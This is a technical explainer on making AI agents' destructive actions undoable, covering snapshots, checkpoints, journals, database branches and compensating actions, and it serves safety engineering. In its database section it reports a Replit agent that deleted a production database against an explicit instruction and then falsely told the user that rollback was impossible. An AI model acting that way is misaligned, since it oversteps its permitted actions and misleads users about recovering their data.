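# Making harmful changes by AI agents reversible: snapshots, journals, embedded recovery data and compensating actions

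## What must be saved for an action to be undone

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on other systems through tools instead of only producing text. Agents edit documents, run database commands, change cloud settings and send messages, often with nobody watching each step, and some of their mistakes destroy work that nobody can rebuild. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two different reports with nearly identical names. The agent mistakes one for a duplicate and deletes the only copy. When the user later asks for the file back, the agent can create a new file with the same name but cannot restore the contents.

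A tool call is one request by an agent to a program, database or outside service. In the folder example, the harmful tool call was a deletion. The prior state is a system's content and settings just before an action changes them. Recovery data is whatever someone saves to rebuild the prior state later. An undo path is recovery data together with a working procedure and the authority to restore from it. A backup of the report on a disk that nobody has permission to read would be recovery data without an undo path.

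*Remediation* (Vanlightly, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent lost a user's files while moving them into a folder it had failed to create.

### Restoring, compensating, and neither

Rewinding an agent does not undo its changes to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state into two layers. The first is the agent's context and beliefs, which are data, so an operator can always roll them back by truncating the conversation. The second is the agent's changes to the outside world, which can be rolled back only for some actions.

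Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if a second action, its inverse, returns the world to exactly how it was. In symbols, exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, where a⁻¹ is the inverse of action a and id means no change. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. For example, the sender of a wrong email can send a correction, and a traveller can cancel a ticket and pay a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

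In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished "protected" actions, which a database system must be able to undo, from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which it cannot undo. According to Gray, once a transaction is final, only another transaction can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, for example, it can correct the error with a second payment, and the books then show both. The second payment is a compensating action because it makes up for the error without erasing the first payment.

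Whether a command is reversible can depend on what was saved before it ran. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as inverses, but only creation can be undone without preparation. Deleting a newly created file puts the folder back as it was, while re-creating a deleted file requires a copy of its content made beforehand. This is why the same paper also lists deletion without a backup as irreversible.

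A saved copy cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the clinic still has all its records, so there is nothing to restore from a backup. The stranger now knows the diagnosis, and the clinic has no way to reverse that.

### Why some actions destroy information

An agent can reverse an action without saved data only if different starting states always lead to different results. Deleting a report does not meet this condition, because the folder looks the same afterwards whatever the report contained. No procedure can therefore recover the text from the folder alone.

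In information theory, conditional entropy measures how much information about the old state is missing from the new one. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone who can see the new state would need to ask to identify the old one, if they asked the best possible questions. If X is the old state and Y is the new one, then H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y), summed over all possible pairs of old and new states. The value is zero when the new state determines the old one. It grows with the number of old states that remain possible and, for a given number, is largest when they are all equally likely.

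Exact restoration needs recovery data of at least H(X|Y) bits on average. For Y and the recovery data S to determine X together, S must remove all the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, which is H(X|Y). S can remove at most H(S) bits of uncertainty, so H(S) must be at least H(X|Y), and storing S takes at least H(S) bits on average.

The result comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which considers messages sent over a noisy telegraph line. An observer sees both the message sent and the message received, and sends the receiver correction data over a separate channel. If that channel can carry H(X|Y) bits for each stretch of message, where X is the stretch sent and Y is the stretch received, the receiver can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. With less capacity, this is impossible. A backup program that can read a file both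 before and after a change is in the same position as the observer.

In Shannon's worked example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Correcting these ten errors a second takes 81 bits of correction data a second, most of which is needed to locate the errors. By the same arithmetic, if a faulty program flips 1% of the bits at random in a 1 MB file of random data, repairing the 10 kB of damaged bits takes about 81 kB of recovery data.

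The bound is an average over the states in which the action might run, so a single case can need less. Y covers everything that survives the action, including data outside the affected file. If the deleted report is also in an old email attachment, or if the agent read the whole report and someone kept the transcript, H(X|Y) is zero and nothing more needs to be saved. Relying on either copy is unwise without knowing that it will still be there.

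### Four worked examples

The amount to save varies greatly between actions that look equally simple. In each case, the restorer has a log of the tool call.

**Renaming a file** leaves its contents unchanged, so undoing it usually requires saving only the old name. That takes a few dozen bytes, whatever the file's size. But on many systems, renaming a file to a name already in use overwrites the file that had that name, and the old name alone will not bring the overwritten file back.

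Appending a line to a file leaves all the earlier bytes in place, so undoing the change means cutting the file back to its old length. An eight-byte number can record that length for any file a present-day computer can hold. The database engine SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, uses this method. Before a change, it writes the database's original size to a separate file. If a crash interrupts the change, SQLite later trims the database back to that size.

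If a setting has two values and the agent switches it to the other one, switching it again restores it, so only the record of the action must be saved. But a command such as "turn notifications off" gives the same result whether notifications were on or already off, so the recovery data must also record which it was. This takes one bit if both were equally likely.

Suppose an agent overwrites a 1 MB encrypted archive, which is incompressible, with unrelated data. The new contents Y give no information about the old contents X, so H(X|Y) is the full eight million bits and the recovery data has to be about 1 MB. If the old file had been a megabyte of zeros, a few bytes describing it would have been enough. When the new version is a light edit of the old one, only the differences need to be saved.

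*Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation* (Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto, 1999) reached matching figures through practical work on simulations that run ahead on guesses and must roll back when a guess proves wrong. It calculates how many bits a program must save to reverse each type of statement. Adding to a counter needs none, because subtraction reverses it. A choice between two branches needs one bit to record which branch ran, plus whatever the more demanding branch requires. Overwriting a variable of k bytes needs 8k bits, which is the theoretical minimum for incompressible data. For other statements, the savings can be large. In the paper's model of a network switch with a 100-place buffer, saving two bits replaced saving 103 variables. *Reversing an Imperative Concurrent Programming Language* (2022) applies the same division to programs with several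 parts running at once, restoring overwritten values from storage and undoing an increment with a decrement.

Undoing a whole change can require less saved data than undoing each of its steps separately. Carothers and colleagues point out that moving every item in a list along by one place, with the last going to the front, overwrites every position. A program that saves each old value would store the entire list, but moving the items back the other way reverses the change with nothing saved. Undoing a sort does require saved data, because the sorted list doesn't show the original order. If an agent puts 1,000 different lines into alphabetical order, and every original order was equally likely, recording the original order takes log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits. That is just over 1 kB, usually far less than a second copy of the file.

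### Three requirements for exact restoration

Having enough bits somewhere does not guarantee that an agent can undo its action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, whose main subject is a five-level classification of agent tool calls, set out three requirements for exact restoration:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand records the prior state in full.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
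- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An incomplete record can be hard to spot. Git, a widely used version-control system, keeps small marker files while a user is partway through merging two lines of work. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool commit (record) changes in the middle of such a merge and then ran the documented undo command. The command restored the project's files, its recorded history and the list of changes waiting for the next commit, but it did not restore the merge markers in either of two test cases. Someone looking through the files would see nothing wrong, but the next commit would enter the history as an ordinary one, with no link to the other line of work. Two test cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that the command doesn't always restore everything.

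Anyone who promises to restore everything exactly also has to specify which state that covers. The same experiments left out file timestamps and some of Git's internal records, which is reasonable as long as nobody depends on them.

An agent may also lack the authority to undo an action. Suppose an agent removes a colleague from a shared project by mistake. The project's audit log shows exactly which role she had, so the recovery data is complete. But the agent's account is allowed to remove members and not to add them, so an administrator has to restore her. Waghmare and Sufi make the general point that an audit log can meet the recording requirement without meeting either of the other two requirements. An agent can also lose the authority to reverse an action by taking that action, for instance when it revokes its own access.

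The requirement about outsiders is the only one that saved data cannot meet after the fact. If an agent posts an unpublished sales figure in a public channel and deletes the message five minutes later, the channel returns to its prior state, but everyone who read the message still knows the figure. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi classify intentionally delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

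Undoing a change is harder once someone has seen its result, even when nothing secret is involved. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server whose operators could rewind the whole machine, repair it and then replay what users had done in the meantime. If the repair altered the spam filter, a message that a user had already read might disappear from the inbox. Differences in anything nobody had yet seen were acceptable, since they were the purpose of the repair, but the server had to compensate for the inconsistency when a user had seen the old version.

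Someone may also have built on the change before it is undone. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool created a database table, a later user added a row to it, and the undo procedure then dropped the table. This returned the database to its original state but deleted the later user's row. Matching the original state is therefore a poor test of success once other people have made changes. The test also has to check that their changes survive.

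### Four mechanisms

If an action destroys information, the recovery data must be saved before the action runs. SQLite, for example, forces the original contents onto the disk before it changes the database file. Because an action can't be undone if its recovery record is lost, Gray advises keeping these records on several devices that are unlikely to fail together.

Engineers have four main ways to provide for recovery. A snapshot records the state of a whole file tree, disk, database or running sandbox (an isolated computing environment) at one moment. A journal records individual changes in order, with enough detail to reverse or repeat each one. Embedded recovery data is information for restoring protected content that is hidden in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image. A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier action without erasing it.

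The lower bound of H(X|Y) bits applies to snapshots, journals and embedded data because all three are meant to restore the exact prior state. A compensating action does not have to restore that state, so it can work even when nobody saved it. It still requires some record of what happened. For example, a shop cannot refund a payment without knowing who paid and how much.

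## Snapshots of files and running sandboxes

The simplest protection against an unknown mistake is to save everything before the agent starts, because then nobody has to predict which file it will damage. Copying a whole disk before every task would be slow and soon fill the disk. Snapshots save most of that time and space through copy-on-write, which keeps old blocks of data in place and writes changes elsewhere, so a snapshot takes up space only as data changes.

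### Copy-on-write, block by block

A file system stores each file in blocks, often of 4 KB, and keeps a list of where the blocks are. Suppose a 16 KB report fills four blocks, A, B, C and D. To take a snapshot, the file system copies the list but not the blocks, so the live file and the snapshot share all four.

An agent then rewrites a paragraph in the second block, B. Because the snapshot still points to B, the file system writes the new text to a free block, E, and points the live file's list to E. To restore the report, the file system points the live list back to B.

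| Moment | Live file | Snapshot | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | A B C D | none | 4 |
| After the snapshot | A B C D | A B C D | 4 |
| After the edit | A E C D | A B C D | 5 |
| After the restore | A B C D | A B C D | 4 |

The file system can free a block once no live file and no snapshot points to it. After the restore, nothing points to E, so the file system can free it. If the user keeps the edit and deletes the snapshot instead, the file system frees B and keeps the other three old blocks, which the live file still uses. If the agent deletes the whole report, the snapshot still points to all four blocks, so the deletion frees no space until someone deletes the snapshot too.

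A snapshot of this kind is not a second copy. A disk fault in block A damages the live file and the snapshot together.

Sharing by block also uses more space than the theoretical minimum, because changing one letter takes up a new 4 KB block when a few bytes would be enough to reverse the change. In return, the file system needs no information about the edit. Without block sharing, the overhead is higher still. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that overwrote 4 KB in files of up to 1 MB while preserving the old versions. The common Linux file system ext4 copied the entire file each time, so the overhead grew with the file's size. On XFS, which can share blocks between versions, the overhead stayed flat.

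### What coding agents save

Coding agents have a narrower form of snapshot, usually called a checkpoint. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves one before each user prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. To go back, a user picks an earlier prompt from a menu and restores the files, the conversation or both.

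These checkpoints cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, which Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. They do not cover changes made by shell commands, which are text instructions sent to the operating system. None of the three tools is meant for deleting files, so an agent that deletes a file will normally use the shell command `rm`, and rewinding will not bring the file back. CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, offers the same restore choices and has the same gap. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives `rm` as an example of a command whose changes are not covered.

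In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that 60.4% of tool calls ran a shell command. Many of these commands only read files, but the text of a command often does not reveal which. For example, a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints one line or deletes a folder. Only 5.3% of the 12,483 shell commands contained the symbols that explicitly send output to a file.

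Wu and colleagues also point out that the rewind functions of coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, miss installed packages and running programs. Claude Code also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or by the user by hand. It skips files that are links to other files, and warns the user when it does. Since a checkpoint contains only files, it can't restore a row in a remote database. Anthropic recommends a tool such as Git for permanent history.

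The timing of checkpoints matters as well as their coverage. If an agent works for an hour on one prompt, the only checkpoint is at the start of that hour. Restoring it removes the harmful edit along with every good edit the agent made through the same tools.

### Saving running programs

Restoring files alone can leave a computer in a state it was never in before. Suppose an agent edits a web server's settings file and restarts the server, and someone then restores the old file. The server keeps using the new settings because it has already read them into memory, while the file on disk contains the old ones.

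Process checkpointing deals with this by saving running programs too. The system pauses a program and records the contents of its memory, the files it has open and the point it has reached in its code. It can later rebuild the program from that record and let it continue. On Linux, the CRIU tool does this for individual programs, while virtual-machine software can save an entire simulated computer. Later checkpoints can be smaller than the first because the operating system marks each page of memory when a program writes to it, and the next checkpoint needs to store only the marked pages.

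Wu and colleagues tested how much the running programs matter. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved, interrupted each run once at a random point and tried different ways of recovering. With a live model, restoring only the conversation led to success on 28% of the tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to 34%. Restarting from the beginning worked, but the median task took 1.55 times as long.

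Whether restoring the conversation and files is enough depends on the kind of work. It was enough every time in a later test on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, because the result depends on the final edits to the code. Recovering a damaged document is closer to that case, but recovering when an agent was reconfiguring a server may require restoring the memory too.

### Crab and DeltaBox

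Saving memory takes much longer than saving files. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, each file snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, even when many sandboxes were saving at once. Saving the memory of 16 programs of 128 MB each at the same time took 1.3 seconds, and 64 programs of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn (one model reply and the actions the agent carries out from it) made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

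Crab, the system Wu and colleagues built, reduces this overhead by saving only when something has changed. A monitor inside the operating system records which files and programs each turn affects. At the end of the turn, Crab works out the net change since the last checkpoint, so a temporary file that the agent created and removed within the turn doesn't count. It then saves the files, the memory, both or neither. If only the files changed, it pairs the new file snapshot with the last saved memory. More than 75% of turns left nothing that needed saving.

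Crab saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's next reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent cannot act again before its previous state is saved. In tests with one crash per task, every task recovered correctly, and total time stayed within 1.9% of that of a run with no crash and no checkpoints.

DeltaBox speeds up each checkpoint instead of reducing the number of checkpoints. Dong and colleagues designed it for agents that search by trying one approach, then going back to try another, which can require dozens of restores in a single task. They found that an average search step changed about 12% of the sandbox's memory and 0.005% of its files.

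DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. The agent writes to the top layer and reads through it to the older layers below. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and places an empty one above it. A restore switches back to the earlier stack of frozen layers and adds a new empty layer. The restore takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however far back the checkpoint is.

To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox clones the agent's running process and freezes the clone. The two share memory by copy-on-write, so the clone uses little extra memory at first. To restore, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers and makes a new clone from the frozen one. It also saves the memory to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen clone to free memory. Restoring from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds, compared with 1.86 from the frozen clone.

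Dong and colleagues compared average times on recorded searches for bug fixes. E2B and CubeSandbox are existing sandbox systems that save and restore whole virtual machines.

| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Fresh copy of files, then repeating all earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

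DeltaBox restores the agent's process and the folder that holds the task's code, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. Undoing damage to a system file outside that folder would require one of the slower methods. Frozen clones also take up memory. Without a limit on how many DeltaBox kept, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox therefore deletes saved states that the search can no longer return to, unless a state still in use depends on them.

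### Rolling back the agent's context

An agent's context is the text the model reads before each decision, including its instructions, earlier actions and their results. Restoring a snapshot can make this text wrong. If the agent created a table and the restore removed it, the context still contains a message that the table exists, and the agent may try to use it. Deleting everything added to the context after the restore point removes such messages, but it also removes the evidence of what went wrong, so the agent may repeat the mistake.

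*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of rollback with a short note on what the agent has learned. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the context and the agent's working folder. If the agent judges that it can't make more progress, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, picks one and writes the note. AgentRewind then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It takes earlier results from its log instead of rerunning the commands, which could repeat their effects.

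The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks that two OpenAI models completed.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
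| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the difference between AgentRewind and starting again was not statistically significant. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for agents that simply continued.

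Zhuang and colleagues then tested the system with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. Success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the files were restored but the context was not, and to 51.2% when both were restored but the agent received no note. The worst result, 43.9%, came from rolling back the context and leaving the files changed. Agents that never rolled back did much better, at 62.2%, probably because the agent with only its context rolled back was working among changes that its context no longer fully described. Claude Code's menu includes the same combination, restoring the conversation while keeping the current code, so a user who chooses it should tell the agent what has changed.

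*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores files, running programs and some remote data to an earlier point but keeps the whole context. It adds a notice that a rollback has happened, describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. In the paper's tests on a Mario platform game, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as high as one that could not. Zhuang and colleagues' results favour rolling the context back too, but nobody has compared the two systems directly.

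### Choosing the restore point

A rollback should go back far enough to remove the problem, but not so far that it discards good work. AgentRewind lets the agent choose how far to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives that choice to a separate procedure called Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR).

RIR first decides when to review the agent's progress. The agent can ask for a review, and one also happens automatically after a set number of steps. After each review that lets the agent continue, a language model rates how urgent the next one is, from 0 to 1. If that rating is ρ, the next review comes after

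L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, a rating of 0.5 leads to a review after six steps, and a rating of 1 after four.

If the review finds that the agent should return to an earlier state, a language model first identifies the part of the run that probably caused the failure. It then compares descriptions of the states saved in that part to find the latest one in which the cause of the failure is absent. Suppose an agent in a simulated laboratory spills its only sample at step 12 and discovers the problem at step 20. Every state saved after the spill lacks the sample, so the model should choose the state saved just before step 12, which keeps the first eleven steps. The model can misjudge the cause and choose the wrong state.

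RIR also separates what the agent learned from what was true only before the rollback. For example, the agent can remember that a sample dissolves in water, but it has to check again whether the sample is in the beaker, because that may no longer be true. Its memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The agent gets the current state from the restored checkpoint, not from this memory.

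Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools such as web search. Its average success rates across the three were 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5% with three different models, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best competing method for each model. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 76.8% with the full method, 69.4% with rollback but not the memory, 70.5% with the memory but not rollback, and 67.9% with neither. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the two together.

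Reviewing more often did not help by itself. Relying only on the agent's own requests gave 73.4%, and adding reviews at fixed intervals lowered this to 69.0%. The full method, which uses adjustable intervals, needed fewer reviews than the fixed schedule and did better.

These methods evaluate a restore point mainly by whether the task succeeds afterwards. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses an example to show why this can mislead. An agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. A system that always restores the newest checkpoint resumes from B. The agent may still repair the document and finish the task, so the final result looks fine and nobody notices that the system restored a rejected version.

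Zhang and Liu propose restoring a state only if current evidence supports it. In this example, the newest such state is A, provided its approval still applies. If no saved state qualifies, or the next step would be unsafe from any of them, the system should stop and ask a person. The same caution applies after a harmful change. If an agent has been corrupting a spreadsheet for a week, the newest snapshot contains most of the damage.

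### Finishing a task and undoing harm

Most of these systems are meant to help get work done rather than to undo harm. Crab mainly protects against crashes, and DeltaBox speeds up searches. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, can save a checkpoint every few turns so that a test can resume after a crash. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes freezing an idle sandbox to save computing resources and waking it later. The same mechanisms can undo harm, but a system that works well for its original purpose may not work well for this one. For example, crash recovery aims to restore the newest complete state, and if the agent deleted the wrong folder before the crash, that state won't include the folder.

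The two aims sometimes coincide. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and make a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six files with valid images. Without rollback, the agent later made new broken files, which the program correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but went back to the checkpoint before the catalogue step and recovered the original files, keeping its earlier repairs.

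That recovery depended on a checklist that required the files to be preserved. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks to detect when an agent is stuck. If an agent deletes a family's photos but succeeds in freeing disk space, there is no failed task to prompt a rollback. The owner has to notice the loss, perhaps months later, while the saved state still exists. DeltaBox's rule for deleting old states suits a search that no longer needs them, but it would not protect the photos.

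Snapshots also need to cover more files to undo harm than to help an agent finish a task. AgentRewind's snapshots leave out files of passwords and other secrets, and `.env` files, which often hold a program's private settings. Few tasks would fail because of this, but if an agent overwrote such a file, rewinding could not restore it. Restoring a whole folder can also erase other people's later work, as dropping the table did in Waghmare and Sufi's database test.

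Restoring a snapshot does not undo effects outside the sandbox, whatever the system's aim. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that authorises payment for a school's laptop, then restores a checkpoint from before the purchase to compare another supplier. The restored files contain no record of the payment, so the agent may buy a second laptop unless the system keeps a separate record that survives the restore.

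## Journals, and undoing one change without losing later work

Restoring a snapshot returns everything it covers to an earlier state, erasing any later work people wanted to keep. A journal records each change separately, so a system can reverse some changes and leave the rest alone. Databases have kept journals for decades, mainly to recover from crashes, and the same records can help people undo an agent's mistakes.

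### Write-ahead logging

A database groups related changes into a transaction, which should take effect completely or not at all. For example, if there is a crash while a program is moving money between two accounts, the money must not be taken out of one account without being added to the other. A transaction commits when the database makes its changes final.

Changes reach the disk at different times, so a crash can leave the data files with only some of a transaction's changes. Write-ahead logging lets the database repair this afterwards. In 1992, Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, described an influential version of the method. The database keeps a log, in which a typical record gives the old and new values of one item. Two rules apply:

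- The old value must be in the log on disk before the new value replaces it in the data files.
- A transaction counts as committed only when all its log records, including one that marks the commit, are on disk.

Suppose a shop's database lists 40 lamps, 12 desks and 30 chairs. Transaction A records the sale of five lamps. Meanwhile, transaction B starts setting discontinued items to zero. When the power fails, the log on disk contains four records:

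| Record | Transaction | Item | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Lamps | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | B | Desks | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | A | (commit) | | |
| 4 | B | Chairs | 30 | 0 |

A has committed and B has not. The new figure for desks has reached the data files, but the new figures for lamps and chairs were still in memory. When the database restarts, it goes through the log three times:

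1. The analysis pass finds the transactions that had not finished, in this case B.
2. The redo pass repeats every logged change that is missing from the data files, including B's. This rebuilds the state at the moment of the crash.
3. The undo pass works backwards through B's records and puts the old values back, first for chairs and then for desks.

| Item | Data files after the crash | After the redo pass | After the undo pass |
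|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Desks | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Chairs | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The database also logs its undo steps. After restoring the chairs, it writes a record that marks record 2 as the next to undo, so if the power fails again, the next restart can continue from there. Otherwise, the restart might undo the same change twice. Some log records hold an operation such as "add 5" instead of the old and new values, and subtracting 5 twice would give the wrong answer. Mohan and colleagues report that some systems at the time could undo the same change more than once, which had caused severe problems for customers.

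### Mistakes that have already committed

The undo pass reverses only unfinished transactions. If B was an agent's mistake and had committed, the redo pass would reapply it after a crash, because nothing in the log marks it as a mistake.

An agent may also be unable to cancel a change before it commits. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool for the SQLite database committed each update before returning a result to the agent. `ROLLBACK`, the command for cancelling a transaction, then had no effect because no transaction was open.

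Point-in-time recovery can still bring the data back. An operator restores a full copy of the database from before the mistake, then replays the log and stops just before the harmful change. If the copy dates from midnight and the agent deleted a table at 10:00, the replay covers the ten hours in between. Mohan and colleagues describe using a copy and log in the same way to replace a failed disk, but in that case the replay runs to the end of the log.

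To replace a failed disk, an operator needs only the newest copy and the log written since, but returning the database to an earlier time requires a copy from before that time and the log between the two. If the operator makes a new copy at noon and discards the morning's log, the operator can't return the database to 9:59, even if the midnight copy still exists.

Point-in-time recovery also removes everything that other people did after the chosen moment. To avoid this, the operator can restore into a separate database and copy only the missing rows back. Some databases make this easier by keeping old versions of each row. An update adds a new version and a deletion marks the current one as ended, so someone can look up a row as it was at 9:59 and restore it without changing other rows. This works until the database deletes the old versions.

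People should check for themselves whether such data exists. In a 2025 case that Vanlightly recounts, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database despite an instruction to change nothing. It then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

### Working on a branch

A mistake is easier to discard if it never reaches the main database. With a database branch, an agent works on its own version of the data, and a person or program decides afterwards whether to keep the result. The branch shares unchanged data with the main database, so creating it doesn't require a full copy. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database that runs in a web browser, gives a minimal example in which an agent creates a branch and inserts a row that exists only there. Merging the branch adds the row to the main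 database, while dropping the branch discards it.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer example. An agent adding loyalty tiers to a shop's customer table creates a branch with an empty column for the tiers, then a second branch from the first to fill the column in. Tests show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first branch, creates a third from it with different thresholds, and merges that one when its tests pass, so the live customer table never contains the bad tiers.

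Neon, a cloud service based on PostgreSQL, creates a branch by marking a position in its write-ahead log. The branch and its parent share the log up to that position and have separate logs afterwards. Neon rebuilds the data for each from its own log when someone needs it. The database Dolt stores data in a tree and labels each part with a code calculated from its contents. Identical parts have identical labels, so branches can share them, and Dolt can quickly find where two branches differ.

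An ordinary database transaction is a poor substitute because it gives the agent only one line of work, and returning to an earlier point discards everything after it. Leaving a transaction open for hours also forces many databases to keep old row versions that they would otherwise delete.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching on five simulated kinds of agent work, and none of the six completed all five within two hours. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

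These delays matter most to agents that explore hundreds of alternatives. Protecting a database from an agent's mistakes may require only one branch per task. Dolt did complete the tests of software development, data cleaning and tracing the cause of a failure.

Merging is a more important limitation for undoing harm. Of the systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches. Neon supported neither, so someone would have to repeat the approved changes on the main database. The tests had no other users, so they do not show how well merging works when people have changed the main database since the branch was created.

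A branch protects the main database only if a person or a check catches the mistake before the merge. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps its changes only if they pass automatic checks. The system looks for errors during execution, has a language model review the work and measures whether the evidence the agent gathered makes the model more confident in its code. If a check fails, the agent discards the attempt and tries again, but it would still commit a wrong deletion that passed the checks.

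### When someone else has edited since

Suppose an agent edits a shared report at 10:00, a colleague edits it at 10:30, and someone discovers the agent's error at 11:00. Restoring the snapshot from before 10:00 would remove both the error and the colleague's work. A more cautious rule is to restore the snapshot only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. Here it has changed, so the system would leave the file alone and ask a person. The colleague's work would survive, but the error would remain until someone fixed it by hand.

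A three-way merge can often remove the error and keep the colleague's work. It compares two versions of a file with a common starting point and combines the changes found in each. When two people edit copies of the same file, the starting point is the original. To undo the agent's edit, the starting point is the file as the agent left it, and the two versions are the text from before that edit and the current text.

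| | Before the agent's edit | Agent's version (10:00) | Current version (10:30) | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Sales rose 4%. | Sales rose 40%. | Sales rose 40%. | Sales rose 4%. |
| Paragraph 2 | Costs fell. | Costs fell. | Costs fell by 2%. | Costs fell by 2%. |

In paragraph 1, only the earlier text differs from the agent's version, so the merge uses the earlier text. In paragraph 2, only the current text differs, so the merge uses the current text. If both texts differ from the agent's version and from each other in the same place, the merge reports a conflict and a person has to choose.

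This method needs copies of the file from before and just after the agent's edit. With only the earlier copy, a program could detect that both paragraphs had changed but not who had changed each one.

Waghmare and Sufi tested all three policies on four small text files that differed only in their characters and line endings. They put each file through four situations, which gave 48 observations. All four files gave the same results:

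| Situation | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
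| No copy saved beforehand | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit |

Only the merge both removed the error and kept the later work, and only when the edits were in different places. Because the four files were so alike, the experiment shows what each policy does in each situation, but not how often the situations arise. It also did not test what happens when a colleague saves the file during the recovery.

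For some kinds of data, a system can undo one change to an item and keep a later change to the same item. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 5 to a stock figure of 40, and a colleague then adds 3, making 48. Restoring the old value of 40 would lose the colleague's change, but subtracting 5 gives the correct figure of 43. This requires the journal to record the operation, not just the values before and after it.

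A later change can also make the undo unnecessary. *Baseline* (2025), which proposes a way to track versions of data, defines selective undo as producing the data as it would be if the unwanted operation had never happened but all the later ones had. If someone has since overwritten the value that the agent wrote, undoing the agent's write should have no effect. This rule works for a price that a colleague has replaced, but if the colleague only corrected the spelling in a sentence the agent wrote, the agent's false claim would remain after the undo.

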